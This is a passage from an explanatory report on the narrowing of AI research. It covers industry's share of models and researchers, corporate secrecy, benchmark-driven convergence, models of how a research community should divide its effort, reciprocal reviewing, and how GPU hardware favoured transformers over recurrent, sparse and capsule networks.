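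without topics: e^0.90 ≈ 2.5

with the most detailed topics: e^0.76 ≈ 2.1

A paper with a company author thus tended to receive 2.1 to 2.5 times as many citations as a similar paper without one. Popular topics explain only a small part of the gap.

The model does not account for who the authors were. Companies hired researchers who were already well known, and such people attract citations wherever they work. Liang and colleagues did adjust for the authors' citation records, and found a much smaller advantage. Their estimates imply that a purely industrial team collected roughly 20 per cent more citations in three years than a comparable academic team, and a mixed team just under 40 per cent more. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Klinger and colleagues modelled average citations, which a few famous papers can dominate, while Liang and colleagues modelled the logarithm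 of citations, which gives such papers less weight. Still, a good part of the apparent doubling probably reflects well-known authors and a few famous papers.

Citations are also an imperfect sign that researchers changed direction. A hospital team that trains a network on brain scans will cite the training algorithm it used, but its research is still about medicine. Liang and colleagues found that industrial teams disproportionately cite other industrial teams, so some of the extra citations come from within the industry.

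Joint papers are a more direct form of contact. Klinger and colleagues ranked universities by how much they collaborated with companies. AI papers from the top ten averaged 23.4 citations, compared with 10.3 for those from universities below rank 500. The five most frequent partners were Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Georgia Tech, and the first four were also among the narrowest universities. Companies may have drawn them towards corporate topics, or may have chosen departments that already worked on what the companies needed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

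Liang and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that contact with industry is enough to make academics more conventional. Mixed teams with academics as first and last authors, who are usually the people in charge, produced work that resembled academic research, with more novelty and fewer citations, while the work of mixed teams led from industry resembled industrial research.

### Who can build the largest models

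Companies have a firmer hold on the resources for large experiments. As MIT Sloan describes, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, traditionally the domain of universities, and was influencing its direction. They collected figures on people, papers, models and benchmarks:

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
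|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities, by first destination | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences, including joint papers | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, including joint work | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Industry's share rose far more for large models than for papers, which fits an explanation based on compute. In 2021, industry's image-classification models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also report that demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform for researchers had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that supply was meeting only a fifth of it. US civilian government agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

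The gap between industry and academia has remained wide. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counts 95 notable models in 2025, using Epoch AI's list. Industry produced 87 of them, collaborations between industry and academia produced five, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. Yet academia wrote 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024, and industry wrote 11.5 per cent.

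The definition of "notable" exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* can count a model as notable because it cost over a million dollars to train or has over a million monthly users. A company's routine update could meet either criterion, but a university's cheap experiment has to improve on the best existing results, attract many citations or acquire historical importance. Still, no plausible change of definition would bring the ratio of 87 to one close to parity.

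By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined power of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, equivalent to another 2 million. A university group with a new architecture can train a small version, but usually only a company can afford to test it at full size. Results on a small budget can mislead, so companies have a large influence over which ideas get a fair test. None of the topic counts would register this influence, because the group can still publish its paper on the small version.

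Companies also supply much of the software. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) points to Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch as a way companies influence academic work. These free libraries save researchers a great deal of programming if their method trains roughly as a neural network does. To set a benchmark record, a researcher now usually has to beat a company's model.

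### What happens to researchers who join

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on the movement of researchers. It links publications to American employment records and follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. "Industry" here means every employer except colleges, universities and business schools, so it would include a hospital or a non-profit institute. Most of the growth in departures from academia came from young researchers joining large, long-established firms.

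Money is an obvious reason for researchers to leave academia for industry. In 2001 the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year, roughly twice as much as their academic counterparts. By 2021 they earned $1.94 million, nearly five times as much as their academic counterparts, adjusted for inflation. Researchers who left academia for good then published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents.

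Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. An acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that such moves remove about 1,000 AI papers a year from the public literature, or about 0.4% of the 258,000 AI publications Stanford HAI counted in 2024. The loss matters more if the missing papers would have been unusually good, which is plausible given whom the firms hire.

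The direct evidence on novelty comes from a later study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025). Using OpenAlex publication records, they found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. After the move, their research tended to become less novel and have less impact.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, if a company hires people just after their most original work, their next papers will on average be less original whether they move or not, so the size of the effect depends on a good comparison with similar people who stayed. Second, when someone publishes 65 per cent less than before, the remaining papers may not be representative of their work, especially if the employer keeps the most valuable ideas to itself. Published novelty could therefore fall even if the research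 itself is as original as before.

### Research that no longer appears

Leading laboratories have also become more secretive about their models. In 2020, about half of notable models came with openly available training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 models and made it fully open source for four. Stanford HAI adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

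Stanford University (2025) reports that AI companies' scores on a transparency index have generally fallen. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship model, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report only after a long delay.

Research that companies don't publish is a serious problem for measuring the diversity of AI research from papers. Klinger and colleagues recognised this problem in their own data, but they expected companies to hold back mainly applied work, and including that work would have made the data look less diverse. That was a reasonable guess in 2020, when companies published freely and seemed more inclined than universities to release code. But companies now withhold details such as how they design and train their main models.

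The missing research could bias the counts in either direction. AI research is more concentrated than the literature suggests if every large laboratory is privately refining the same kind of transformer, and less concentrated if some are trying quite different designs. A company that had replaced the transformer in its best model would have a commercial reason to keep quiet about it. Outsiders would then keep publishing about transformers, and a topic model would show no change.

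### Did companies lead or follow?

Companies may have concentrated on deep learning because it already worked. The order of events around 2012 supports this explanation. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, and the year after its success Google bought Hinton's start-up and hired AlexNet's three creators. Liang and colleagues found that academia still produced most of the best-performing models around then. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that deep-learning researchers were more likely than others to leave for industry, so companies were recruiting people who had chosen the method at universities. A firm that hires deep-learning specialists will publish mostly on deep learning even if it doesn't tell them what to study.

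Deep learning's success can explain why companies showed little interest in symbolic AI, but not why they did relatively little work on medicine, since deep learning also works on medical scans. It is even less able to explain their neglect of law and ethics. A likelier reason is that the companies' main businesses were search, advertising and online services. How much this matters for the field depends on whether academics continue the work that companies neglect, and in Klinger and colleagues' data they did.

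Companies took more of the lead after 2017. Google introduced the transformer, and OpenAI developed the GPT models and published the best-known scaling laws. Academics then adopted the transformer in one subject after another. They might have done the same if a university had invented it, since it did well on their problems, so its adoption doesn't show that they gave in to corporate pressure. Jurowetzki and colleagues report that universities caught up with industry in deep learning, as one would expect under either explanation.

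To separate the two, a study would need to follow researchers or departments before and after they began working with companies, and compare them with similar ones that never did. Klinger and colleagues, who call their own analysis descriptive rather than causal, suggest such a study. The research on job moves comes closest, but it covers people who left academia, while most AI papers come from people who stayed.

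The case that companies caused the concentration is strongest for scaling. Academics could have developed and spread the transformer without corporate money, as they had developed AlexNet on two graphics chips, but they could not have paid for a long series of ever-larger models. Without those models, the rest of the field would have had far less reason to turn to large language models.

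## Why do researchers converge on one approach, and when is that a mistake?

Corporate money can explain who built the largest models, but most AI papers come from people who could have chosen another subject. They converged on deep learning because the field came to judge progress by one kind of score, and because each new user made the method more attractive to the next. Convergence is a mistake when the neglected approaches have reasonable prospects, would fail for different reasons from the dominant one, and could progress with a modest share of the effort. Otherwise, concentrating on the dominant approach can be the best choice.

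### How one score came to decide

Koch and Peterson trace the concentration to a change in how funders judged AI, drawing on 45 interviews, archives and counts of papers. Until the 1980s the main funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency, which gave leading groups at three universities two to three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers and other grant-holders at meetings for signs of confidence or nervousness.

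In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Each team's system would transcribe recordings it had never processed, the system with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a program built on hand-written rules, and the engineering firm BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which calculates the sequence of words most likely to have produced the sounds. BBN won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model won clearly.

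Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The contest's score was crude because it ignored meaning, idiom and how much a word mattered to its sentence, but within two years it had settled a dispute that decades of argument had not. Similar contests spread to information retrieval and computer vision, and a top score eventually became almost a condition of publication at the main machine-learning conferences.

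Several families of methods coexisted for about 25 years before accuracy scores produced a monoculture, partly because scarce data and slow computers kept their results close together. Researchers also judged methods by other standards, so someone could build a reputation on the second most accurate method if it was best in another respect. Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning required a method to be fast and to need few examples, and Vladimir Vapnik's linked accuracy to simplicity.

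Deep learning ended this balance. With large datasets and graphics chips, it became far more accurate than any other family of methods, though it did badly on the older standards. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the field's practice to "alchemy". Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI laboratory, replied that sticking to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light. By then, research output on the other families had been flat for years while deep learning grew. Koch and Peterson argue that when only a top score earns a prestigious publication, the safest plan is to start from the current best system and improve it slightly.

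The revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and large networks as symbiotic. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are so opaque that reviewers find it hard to judge them by anything else. Both versions concede that the arrangement worked well. The revised paper credits it with "breakneck progress", and the earlier one holds that AI advanced fastest after outsiders took over setting its goals, and largely because they did. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the main ethical criticisms of benchmarks but still calls their success in driving progress undeniable.

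This is the history of one field, and there is no second AI community that kept its old standards to compare it with. Benchmarks alone probably don't explain the narrowing, since several approaches coexisted for a quarter of a century after benchmarks were introduced. The narrowing began when one family of methods could use more data and computing power to score higher and the others could not. Benchmarks then mattered because they had weakened the other reasons for continuing to work on methods that scored lower.

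### What switching did for a career

If the field rewarded conversion to deep learning, the reward should be visible in researchers' careers. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those two conferences until 2022. For each year, they scored how similar the titles and abstracts of a person's new papers were to those of the earlier ones, from 0 to 100, and called this score persistence. The average was 41. They measured a paper's impact by its citation percentile among papers from the same conference and year.

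After 2013, 10 points more persistence was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The penalty was close to zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Unfashionable topics explain only part of the penalty, because it shrank by just a fifth when Bao and colleagues ranked papers against others on the same topic. The people who changed least were those with the most recent papers and those in long-established teams.

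But more persistent researchers also published more, by about 0.28 papers a year for the same 10 points. A researcher trying to maximise papers multiplied by citation rank would have done best by staying close to earlier work. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent member of each pair published 0.84 more papers a year on average. Their citation rank was only about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

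These incentives to switch to deep learning are weaker than the story of a stampede would suggest. They fit another reading of Koch and Peterson's flat lines, in which older methods lost share mainly because newcomers chose deep learning, while many established researchers carried on much as before.

The study cannot settle this, because it measures how similar researchers' work is to their own past work, not how far it is from deep learning. Someone who worked on neural networks in 2005 and never stopped counts as persistent, while someone who moved from support vector machines to causal inference counts as adaptable. The data also contain only papers accepted by the two conferences, whose topics were drifting towards those of ICLR, which deep-learning researchers founded in 2013. The number of people with enough papers to measure fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left had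 been less productive and less cited, and their persistence before 2013 did not predict their departure. Their persistence after 2013 might have, because a researcher whose newer papers on an old method kept being rejected would drop out of the data instead of appearing in it with a low citation rank. The true penalty could therefore be larger.

### When should a community divide its effort?

Koch and Peterson say it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge. But if we make some assumptions about how effort turns into results, we can work out when a research community does better by dividing its effort among different approaches.

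The standard model comes from *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Kitcher (1990). In Kitcher's fable, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They all agree that a chemist is more likely to find it from X-ray photographs than by guessing and building models. Being rational, they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but chemistry would have done better if a few of them had built models.

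The following example adapts the model. A community of 100 researchers can work on approach A or approach B. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is:

A: 0.8 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The 0.8 and 0.4 are ceilings, the chances each approach would have with unlimited effort, so A is twice as promising. The part in brackets rises quickly for the first few people and then flattens. If A and B succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail. With 70 people on A and 30 on B:

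1 − (1 − 0.7758) × (1 − 0.3107) = 0.845

| People on A / B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 79.5% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 90 / 10 | 79.1% | 15.7% | 82.4% |
| 70 / 30 | 77.6% | 31.1% | 84.5% |
| 50 / 50 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 83.2% |

The last 30 people on A raise its chance of success by less than two percentage points. If they worked on B instead, they would give it a 31 per cent chance of success, which is valuable whenever A fails. The best split is about 68 to 32, though anything near it does almost as well. It would be worth having at least one researcher on B unless its maximum chance of success were below about 3 per cent. An approach can therefore be clearly inferior and still be worth pursuing. This is why Kitcher thinks geology was better off for the few people who kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when the physics seemed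 to rule it out.

The result depends on the shape of the curve. Kitcher also considers approaches that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of workers, then quickly, and then slowly again. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings but follow his formula for such a curve, and each needs all 100 people to reach its ceiling. The chance of success is 80 per cent with everyone on A, but 66 per cent with a 70/30 split, because neither group is large enough. If each approach needs only 50 people, an even split is best and gives 88 per cent.

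Much of the disagreement about concentration in AI is over which curve applies. People who think a few researchers with a modest cluster can show that a new architecture works are assuming the first curve, so they see it as wasteful for so many researchers to work on transformers. That concentration is easier to defend for those who assume the critical-mass curve, because they think researchers can learn little about an approach until it has its own chips, software and billion-dollar training runs.

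### Why competition for credit isn't enough

Kitcher asked whether people with less noble motives than finding the truth might serve science better. *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff, 2010) summarises the answer: scientists who compete for credit find a promising approach less attractive the more people are already working on it, so they spread out across different approaches without anyone planning it.

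The effect is strong in the example. Suppose each successful approach earns one prize, shared equally by everyone who worked on it. With all 100 people on A, each expects 0.795/100, or 0.8 per cent of a prize. The first person to move to B expects 2.0 per cent, because B is unlikely to succeed with one worker, but that worker would keep the whole prize. People keep moving until the expected reward is the same on both approaches, about 1.1 per cent of a prize per person, with 72 people on A and 28 on B. The community's chance of success is then 84.5 per cent, within a tenth of a point of the best possible, so researchers acting selfishly divide themselves almost exactly as a planner maximising that chance would.

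Self-interest alone need not cause a monoculture, then, so explaining one means identifying what breaks this mechanism. One possible cause is that only the leading approach gets credit. If conferences accept only papers with top scores and B trails, researchers on B get no credit while they wait, so they all move to A and the chance of success drops back to 79.5 per cent. Even a partial bias can have this effect, since nobody in the example would choose B if a success there brought less than about 41 per cent of the credit for a success on A.

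Researchers may also converge because the reward for using an approach grows with the number of users. De Langhe and Greiff point out that Kitcher's researchers all want the same prize, of fixed size. But when a field is divided over what counts as an interesting problem or a good solution, researchers who use the same approach cite one another's work, review one another's papers and decide how much a discovery matters. They still compete with each other, but they all gain when more people adopt the approach. De Langhe and Greiff compare this to operating systems, where programmers write for the system that most people already use, so even an excellent new one struggles to win customers.

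If the prize for an approach in the example grows in proportion to its number of users, the growth exactly offsets the need to share it. Each person's expected credit then depends only on the approach's chance of success, which rises with every recruit. With 72 people on A and 28 on B, A's chance is 78 per cent and B's is 30 per cent, so people leave B until nobody is left. The outcome also depends on where people start. If only a dozen begin on A, B has the higher chance of success because so many more people work on it. Everyone ends up on B, and the chance of success is 39.7 per cent, half of what it would have been with everyone on A.

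Early accidents can lock in a technology whatever its merits, an idea the economist W. Brian Arthur made well known. *A narrowing of AI research?* draws on his work and gives nuclear power as an example. Early military demand led the industry to settle on light-water reactors, a design less suited to civilian use. Deep learning has similar feedback loops. Its success attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure, and these made the next deep-learning project easier than a project of any other kind.

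In machine translation, such an advantage held back a rival approach for years, but the lock-in was temporary. As Lotfi and colleagues recount, researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead for many years. Those systems had long been tuned and had tools built around them, and a new approach had to recreate much of that work to get comparable results. Neural translation overtook them in the mid-2010s, once faster computers, more data and better training methods allowed it to become competitive quickly. It then scored higher on the same benchmarks that had earlier favored statistical systems.

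Even researchers who foresee that the dominant approach may fail have too little reason to prepare for it. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which people choose between improving the dominant technology and working on a second-best alternative. They favour the dominant technology too strongly, because by the time the alternative is needed, later researchers will have improved on the early work and will collect most of the reward. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that society will one day need the alternative, that it would then be worth 100, and that its original developer would receive a tenth of that. The expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the developer and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for society. If work on the dominant technology is worth 5 to both, the researcher will choose it, although the alternative is worth four times as much to society.

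Acemoglu's argument predicts too little diversity in any field where discoveries build on one another and rewards go to whoever is working when those discoveries become useful. Because it does not depend on benchmarks, chips or large companies, it cannot explain why AI narrowed around 2013 in particular. The lead in accuracy and the feedback loops explain the timing better. But the argument does give a reason to doubt that researchers will diversify again on their own.

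### When both approaches fail together

The case for splitting weakens if A and B share weaknesses. The example assumes that they succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance of an obstacle that defeats both, and that they are independent only when it is absent. Each approach keeps the same overall chance of success, but their failures coincide more often. The 70/30 split then gives 81.9 per cent instead of 84.5, which removes about half the gain from splitting. If the chance of a shared obstacle is 20 per cent, the split gives 78.5 per cent, which is worse than putting everyone on A. A's chance of success can't exceed 80 per cent however many researchers work on it, and the shared obstacle now accounts for all of the remaining 20 per cent, so B would fail in those cases too.

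One method's failure can also make another's success more likely, which makes splitting more valuable. Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that at most one method could be right. Under that assumption, with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, the best split would raise the chance of success from 59.6 to 83.0 per cent. If the two methods were independent, the chance would reach only 68.2 per cent.

The number of approaches in a field is a poor measure of how well the field is protected if the leading one fails. A state space model and a transformer process text differently, but developers usually train both to predict the next word on much the same data. If that kind of training is what limits transformers, it will limit state space models too. A program that reasons with explicit rules might avoid that limit, though it has well-known weaknesses of its own. The more an alternative differs from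 the leading approach, the more the field gains from keeping it, provided it has some real chance of working. But the alternatives that differ most also benefit least from the leading approach's software, chips and trained people, so they cost the most to keep.

### What could be done about it

Klinger and colleagues think their results justify public action to preserve diversity, but they warn of three obstacles. Funders don't know which neglected ideas deserve support. The researchers they fund still need jobs and citations in a field that rewards other work. Public budgets are also small compared with those of companies.

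Scale is less of a problem if alternatives develop along Kitcher's first curve. In the example, moving just ten people to B delivers more than half of the greatest possible gain, so a funder could do much good without coming close to matching the companies. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, reach a compatible result with a different model, in which "followers" build on what others have done and "mavericks" avoid it. Mavericks make the followers around them more productive, and a mixture of the two does best in many kinds of research. But small grants achieve little if an approach needs a critical mass. On the curve where 50 people are enough, ten people on B would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

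Public computing power could ease the critical-mass problem by giving a university group with a new architecture at least one trial large enough to be informative. But if the operators of a public cluster favour projects likely to set a benchmark record, most of the computing time will go to improving transformers, which could help universities without making research any more diverse. It would be better to reserve part of the cluster for larger trials of unusual designs that have already passed a small one. Even then, no public cluster could test more than a few ideas at the size of a leading commercial model.

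Protected funding, meaning long grants that don't depend on current scores, addresses Acemoglu's problem by paying people to work on an alternative before anyone needs it. Lotfi and colleagues recommend such grants, along with protected venues for work that cannot be compared on existing tests. Choosing the recipients is difficult. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews experiments on peer review and finds the evidence consistent with peer review being more dependable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. Reviewers' verdicts also depend on who they are and what they know. A funder could therefore use reviewers to remove unsound proposals, then choose among the rest for variety or by lot instead of relying on an unreliable ranking. A long grant would also protect its holders only while it lasted. Unless universities hire and promote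 on similar terms, sensible young researchers will use the grant for work that is close to deep learning but described as something else.

AI researchers most naturally turn to new benchmarks as a remedy, but there is little reason to expect much from them. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 language-model benchmarks in which models had commonly come close to the maximum score, and they observe that the field responds by building new benchmarks instead of questioning the practice. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, likewise notes that many papers proposing a new benchmark don't examine the assumptions behind benchmarking. A new benchmark can still favour whoever has the most compute. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a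 set of puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A benchmark is more likely to help alternative approaches if it limits the data or compute that entrants may use, or scores them on both accuracy and cost. This would bring back the old practice of plotting accuracy against the number of examples, which allowed a method to lead without being the most accurate.

Changing how papers are reviewed is the least expensive remedy. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that researchers state an idea about how learning works, derive a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right, and run an experiment designed to detect that pattern. Under this proposal, reviewers would not reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score, or demand large experiments when its contribution is conceptual. This would let people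 without much compute publish and keep an idea in circulation, but it cannot replace public computing power because it would not establish whether the idea works at scale.

Some reviewing rules may make convergence worse. Several leading conferences have adopted reciprocal reviewing, which requires authors who submit more papers to review more, to share a growing workload fairly. Lu and colleagues simulated the rule's other possible effects with 100 scientists, of whom five submit about 20 papers in each of 120 rounds and the other 95 submit about two. Each scientist's taste as a reviewer follows from their own research, and having papers accepted reinforces that research. The simulation assigns reviews with a weight of 1 + ρk, where k is the number of papers a scientist submits and ρ is the strength of the rule.

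With ρ at 0, every scientist has the same weight, and the five prolific scientists do about 5 per cent of the reviewing. With ρ at 3, each of the five has a weight of about 61, compared with 7 for an ordinary scientist, and together they do about 31 per cent. With ρ at 15, the highest setting, their share is about 34 per cent. Lu and colleagues did 25 runs at each setting and found that a higher ρ made the scientists' research interests converge faster and the accepted papers cluster more tightly around a few established tastes.

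The simulation shows only that the rule could narrow a field. Lu and colleagues call it an illustration rather than a prediction, because it reduces all research topics to two dimensions and they set its parameters by hand. They could not test the rule on real conferences because it is recent and arrived at the same time as the boom in language models. The result also depends on the assumption that reviewers prefer papers like their own. If prolific authors had broad tastes, or were bored by imitations of their work, having them review more would do less harm and might do some good. The simulation also starts with a conference where all 100 scientists review equally, and the rule would change a real conference less if it already relied on its best-known authors.

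Still, the rule ties the work that prolific authors owe to influence over what gets accepted, and a conference could separate the two. Organisers could charge frequent submitters a fee, or give them checking duties that carry no vote. Either would share the burden without giving a twentieth of the field a third of the votes.

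## Do ideas win because they fit the available chips?

Chips affect which ideas researchers can test, and slow hardware was one reason neural networks took decades to gain recognition. It is much harder to show that a worse idea has ever won because it suited the chips. The capsule network is the best-documented example of an idea that runs badly on modern chips, but it may not have been better than its rivals anyway.

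### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, coined the term for an idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is superior to the alternatives. The argument is roughly this:

1. Researchers take up an idea only if they can run it well enough to get convincing results.
2. How well it runs depends on chips and software that suit some ideas far better than others.
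3. Companies make those chips and software for customers they already have, not for ideas that nobody has tested.
4. So an idea can win or lose for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

Hooker expects the problem to get worse, because chip companies are replacing general-purpose processors with chips specialised for deep learning.

Hooker's oldest case is the analytical engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837 and that could in principle have run any program. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making the parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered several of its principles a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work. The case supports the argument that good ideas can fail for lack of tools, but not that worse ideas can win by suiting the available tools, since no such rival beat the engine.

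Neural networks are the main example. Hooker dates the first version of backpropagation, the method that works out how much each weight contributed to the error, to 1963. Researchers combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, yet most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until the 2010s. An ordinary processor, or CPU, carries out instructions largely in sequence and fetches data through a narrow channel to memory, so it is slow at multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. GPUs, which were built for graphics, happened to remove this obstacle. According to Hooker, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

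Researchers in the 1990s also lacked data. The first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had about 1.46 million images, while the established contest of the time had 19,737 (Dotan and Milli, 2020, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*). A laboratory with a modern GPU in 1995 would still have lacked a million labelled photographs to train on. Better chips would probably have shortened the wait, but it is hard to say by how much.

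Hooker's last historical case is software. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well and neural networks awkwardly. In the 1980s Japan's government paid for a large project to build computers for logic programming. Hooker suggests that symbolic AI owed some of its long popularity to such tools. But John McCarthy designed LISP in the late 1950s for symbolic AI, so researchers had also made a tool to fit the approach they already preferred.

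### Why GPUs suit some computations

The time a computation takes depends on more than the amount of arithmetic:

time = operations / (peak speed of the chip × share of the peak used)

A GPU has thousands of small calculating units, and it reaches its peak speed only when nearly all of them are busy. Multiplying large tables of mostly nonzero numbers keeps them busy, because the chip can calculate thousands of products at once and reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory. The units sit idle when a program has to finish one step before it can start the next, or has to collect numbers from scattered places in memory.

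Training on a text of 4,096 tokens shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each position in the text is a list of 1,024 numbers. A classic recurrent layer updates a summary of the text after every token, and each update multiplies both the new token and the old summary by a table of 1,024 × 1,024 weights. A standard transformer layer has about six times as many weights, and it also compares every position with every other. The number of multiplications is:

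recurrent layer: 2 × 4,096 × 1,024² ≈ 8.6 billion

transformer layer: 12 × 4,096 × 1,024² + 2 × 4,096² × 1,024 ≈ 86 billion

The transformer layer does ten times as much arithmetic as the recurrent layer, but it needs only about six large multiplications in sequence, each covering all positions at once. The recurrent layer needs 4,096 small ones in sequence, because each summary depends on the one before.

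Suppose the chip can do 100 trillion multiplications a second, and any step that has to wait for another takes at least five millionths of a second. The recurrent layer takes 4,096 × 0.000005 seconds, or about 20 milliseconds, and uses less than half a per cent of the chip's peak speed. The transformer layer does more arithmetic but takes only about 0.9 milliseconds, which makes it more than 20 times faster.

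The recurrent layer could use some of the idle capacity by processing many texts at once, and in this example it would match the transformer at about two dozen. But training has to store intermediate results for every position, so memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip, and each pass still takes 4,096 steps no matter how many chips are used. The transformer's advantage is also limited to training, because it too generates text one token at a time.

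Networks with scattered zero weights have a different problem, which is that GPUs can't easily skip the zeros. Researchers can often set most of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, a technique called pruning. If a chip could skip every zero, a network with 90 per cent zeros might run ten times faster. But a GPU multiplies in blocks, and it can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If 90 per cent of the weights are set to zero at random, the chance that a block of 16 × 16 weights is all zeros is 0.9^256, or about two in a trillion. A table of 1,024 × 1,024 weights has 4,096 such blocks, so the chip will almost certainly have to process all of them.

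The program could instead store only the remaining weights and their positions, but storing the positions and fetching numbers from irregular places can use up much of the time this saves. If the zeros filled whole blocks, the chip could skip nine blocks in ten, but forcing them into blocks restricts which weights researchers can remove and may reduce accuracy.

Hooker wrote in 2020 that pruning scattered weights was incompatible with the chips of the day, and predicted that designers would soon fix this because there was wide agreement that such pruning was useful. They have only partly done so. Nvidia's A100, released that year, can run faster when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this is a regular pattern and at most halves the arithmetic.

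### The case of capsule networks

The best-known modern example comes from *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019), by two Google researchers who were working on capsule networks. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed these in 2017 to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which can fail to recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle. A capsule is a group of units that describes one part of an object, such as the nose on a face, including its position and tilt. Each capsule predicts the position of the whole object, and a procedure called routing gives more weight, over several passes, to the predictions that agree.

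Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Programmers normally assemble a network from kernels, which are routines that specialists have tuned by hand for one operation on one type of chip. No kernel existed for the operations that capsules need, so Barham and Isard could either have a compiler generate new kernels or imitate the operations with a chain of existing ones. The compilers of the time were poor at generating kernels. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour-long search produced code that was eight times too slow. Chaining existing kernels was the easiest and fastest solution, but it copied and rearranged about a hundred times more data than necessary.

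According to a later survey, *Learning with Capsules* (2022), Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the parameters of their convolutional network, yet it ran much more slowly and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. By the formula above, a model with a quarter of the operations is faster only if it reaches more than a quarter of its rival's share of peak speed. If the convolutional network reached 40 per cent of the peak, the capsule model had to reach more than 10 per cent to run faster.

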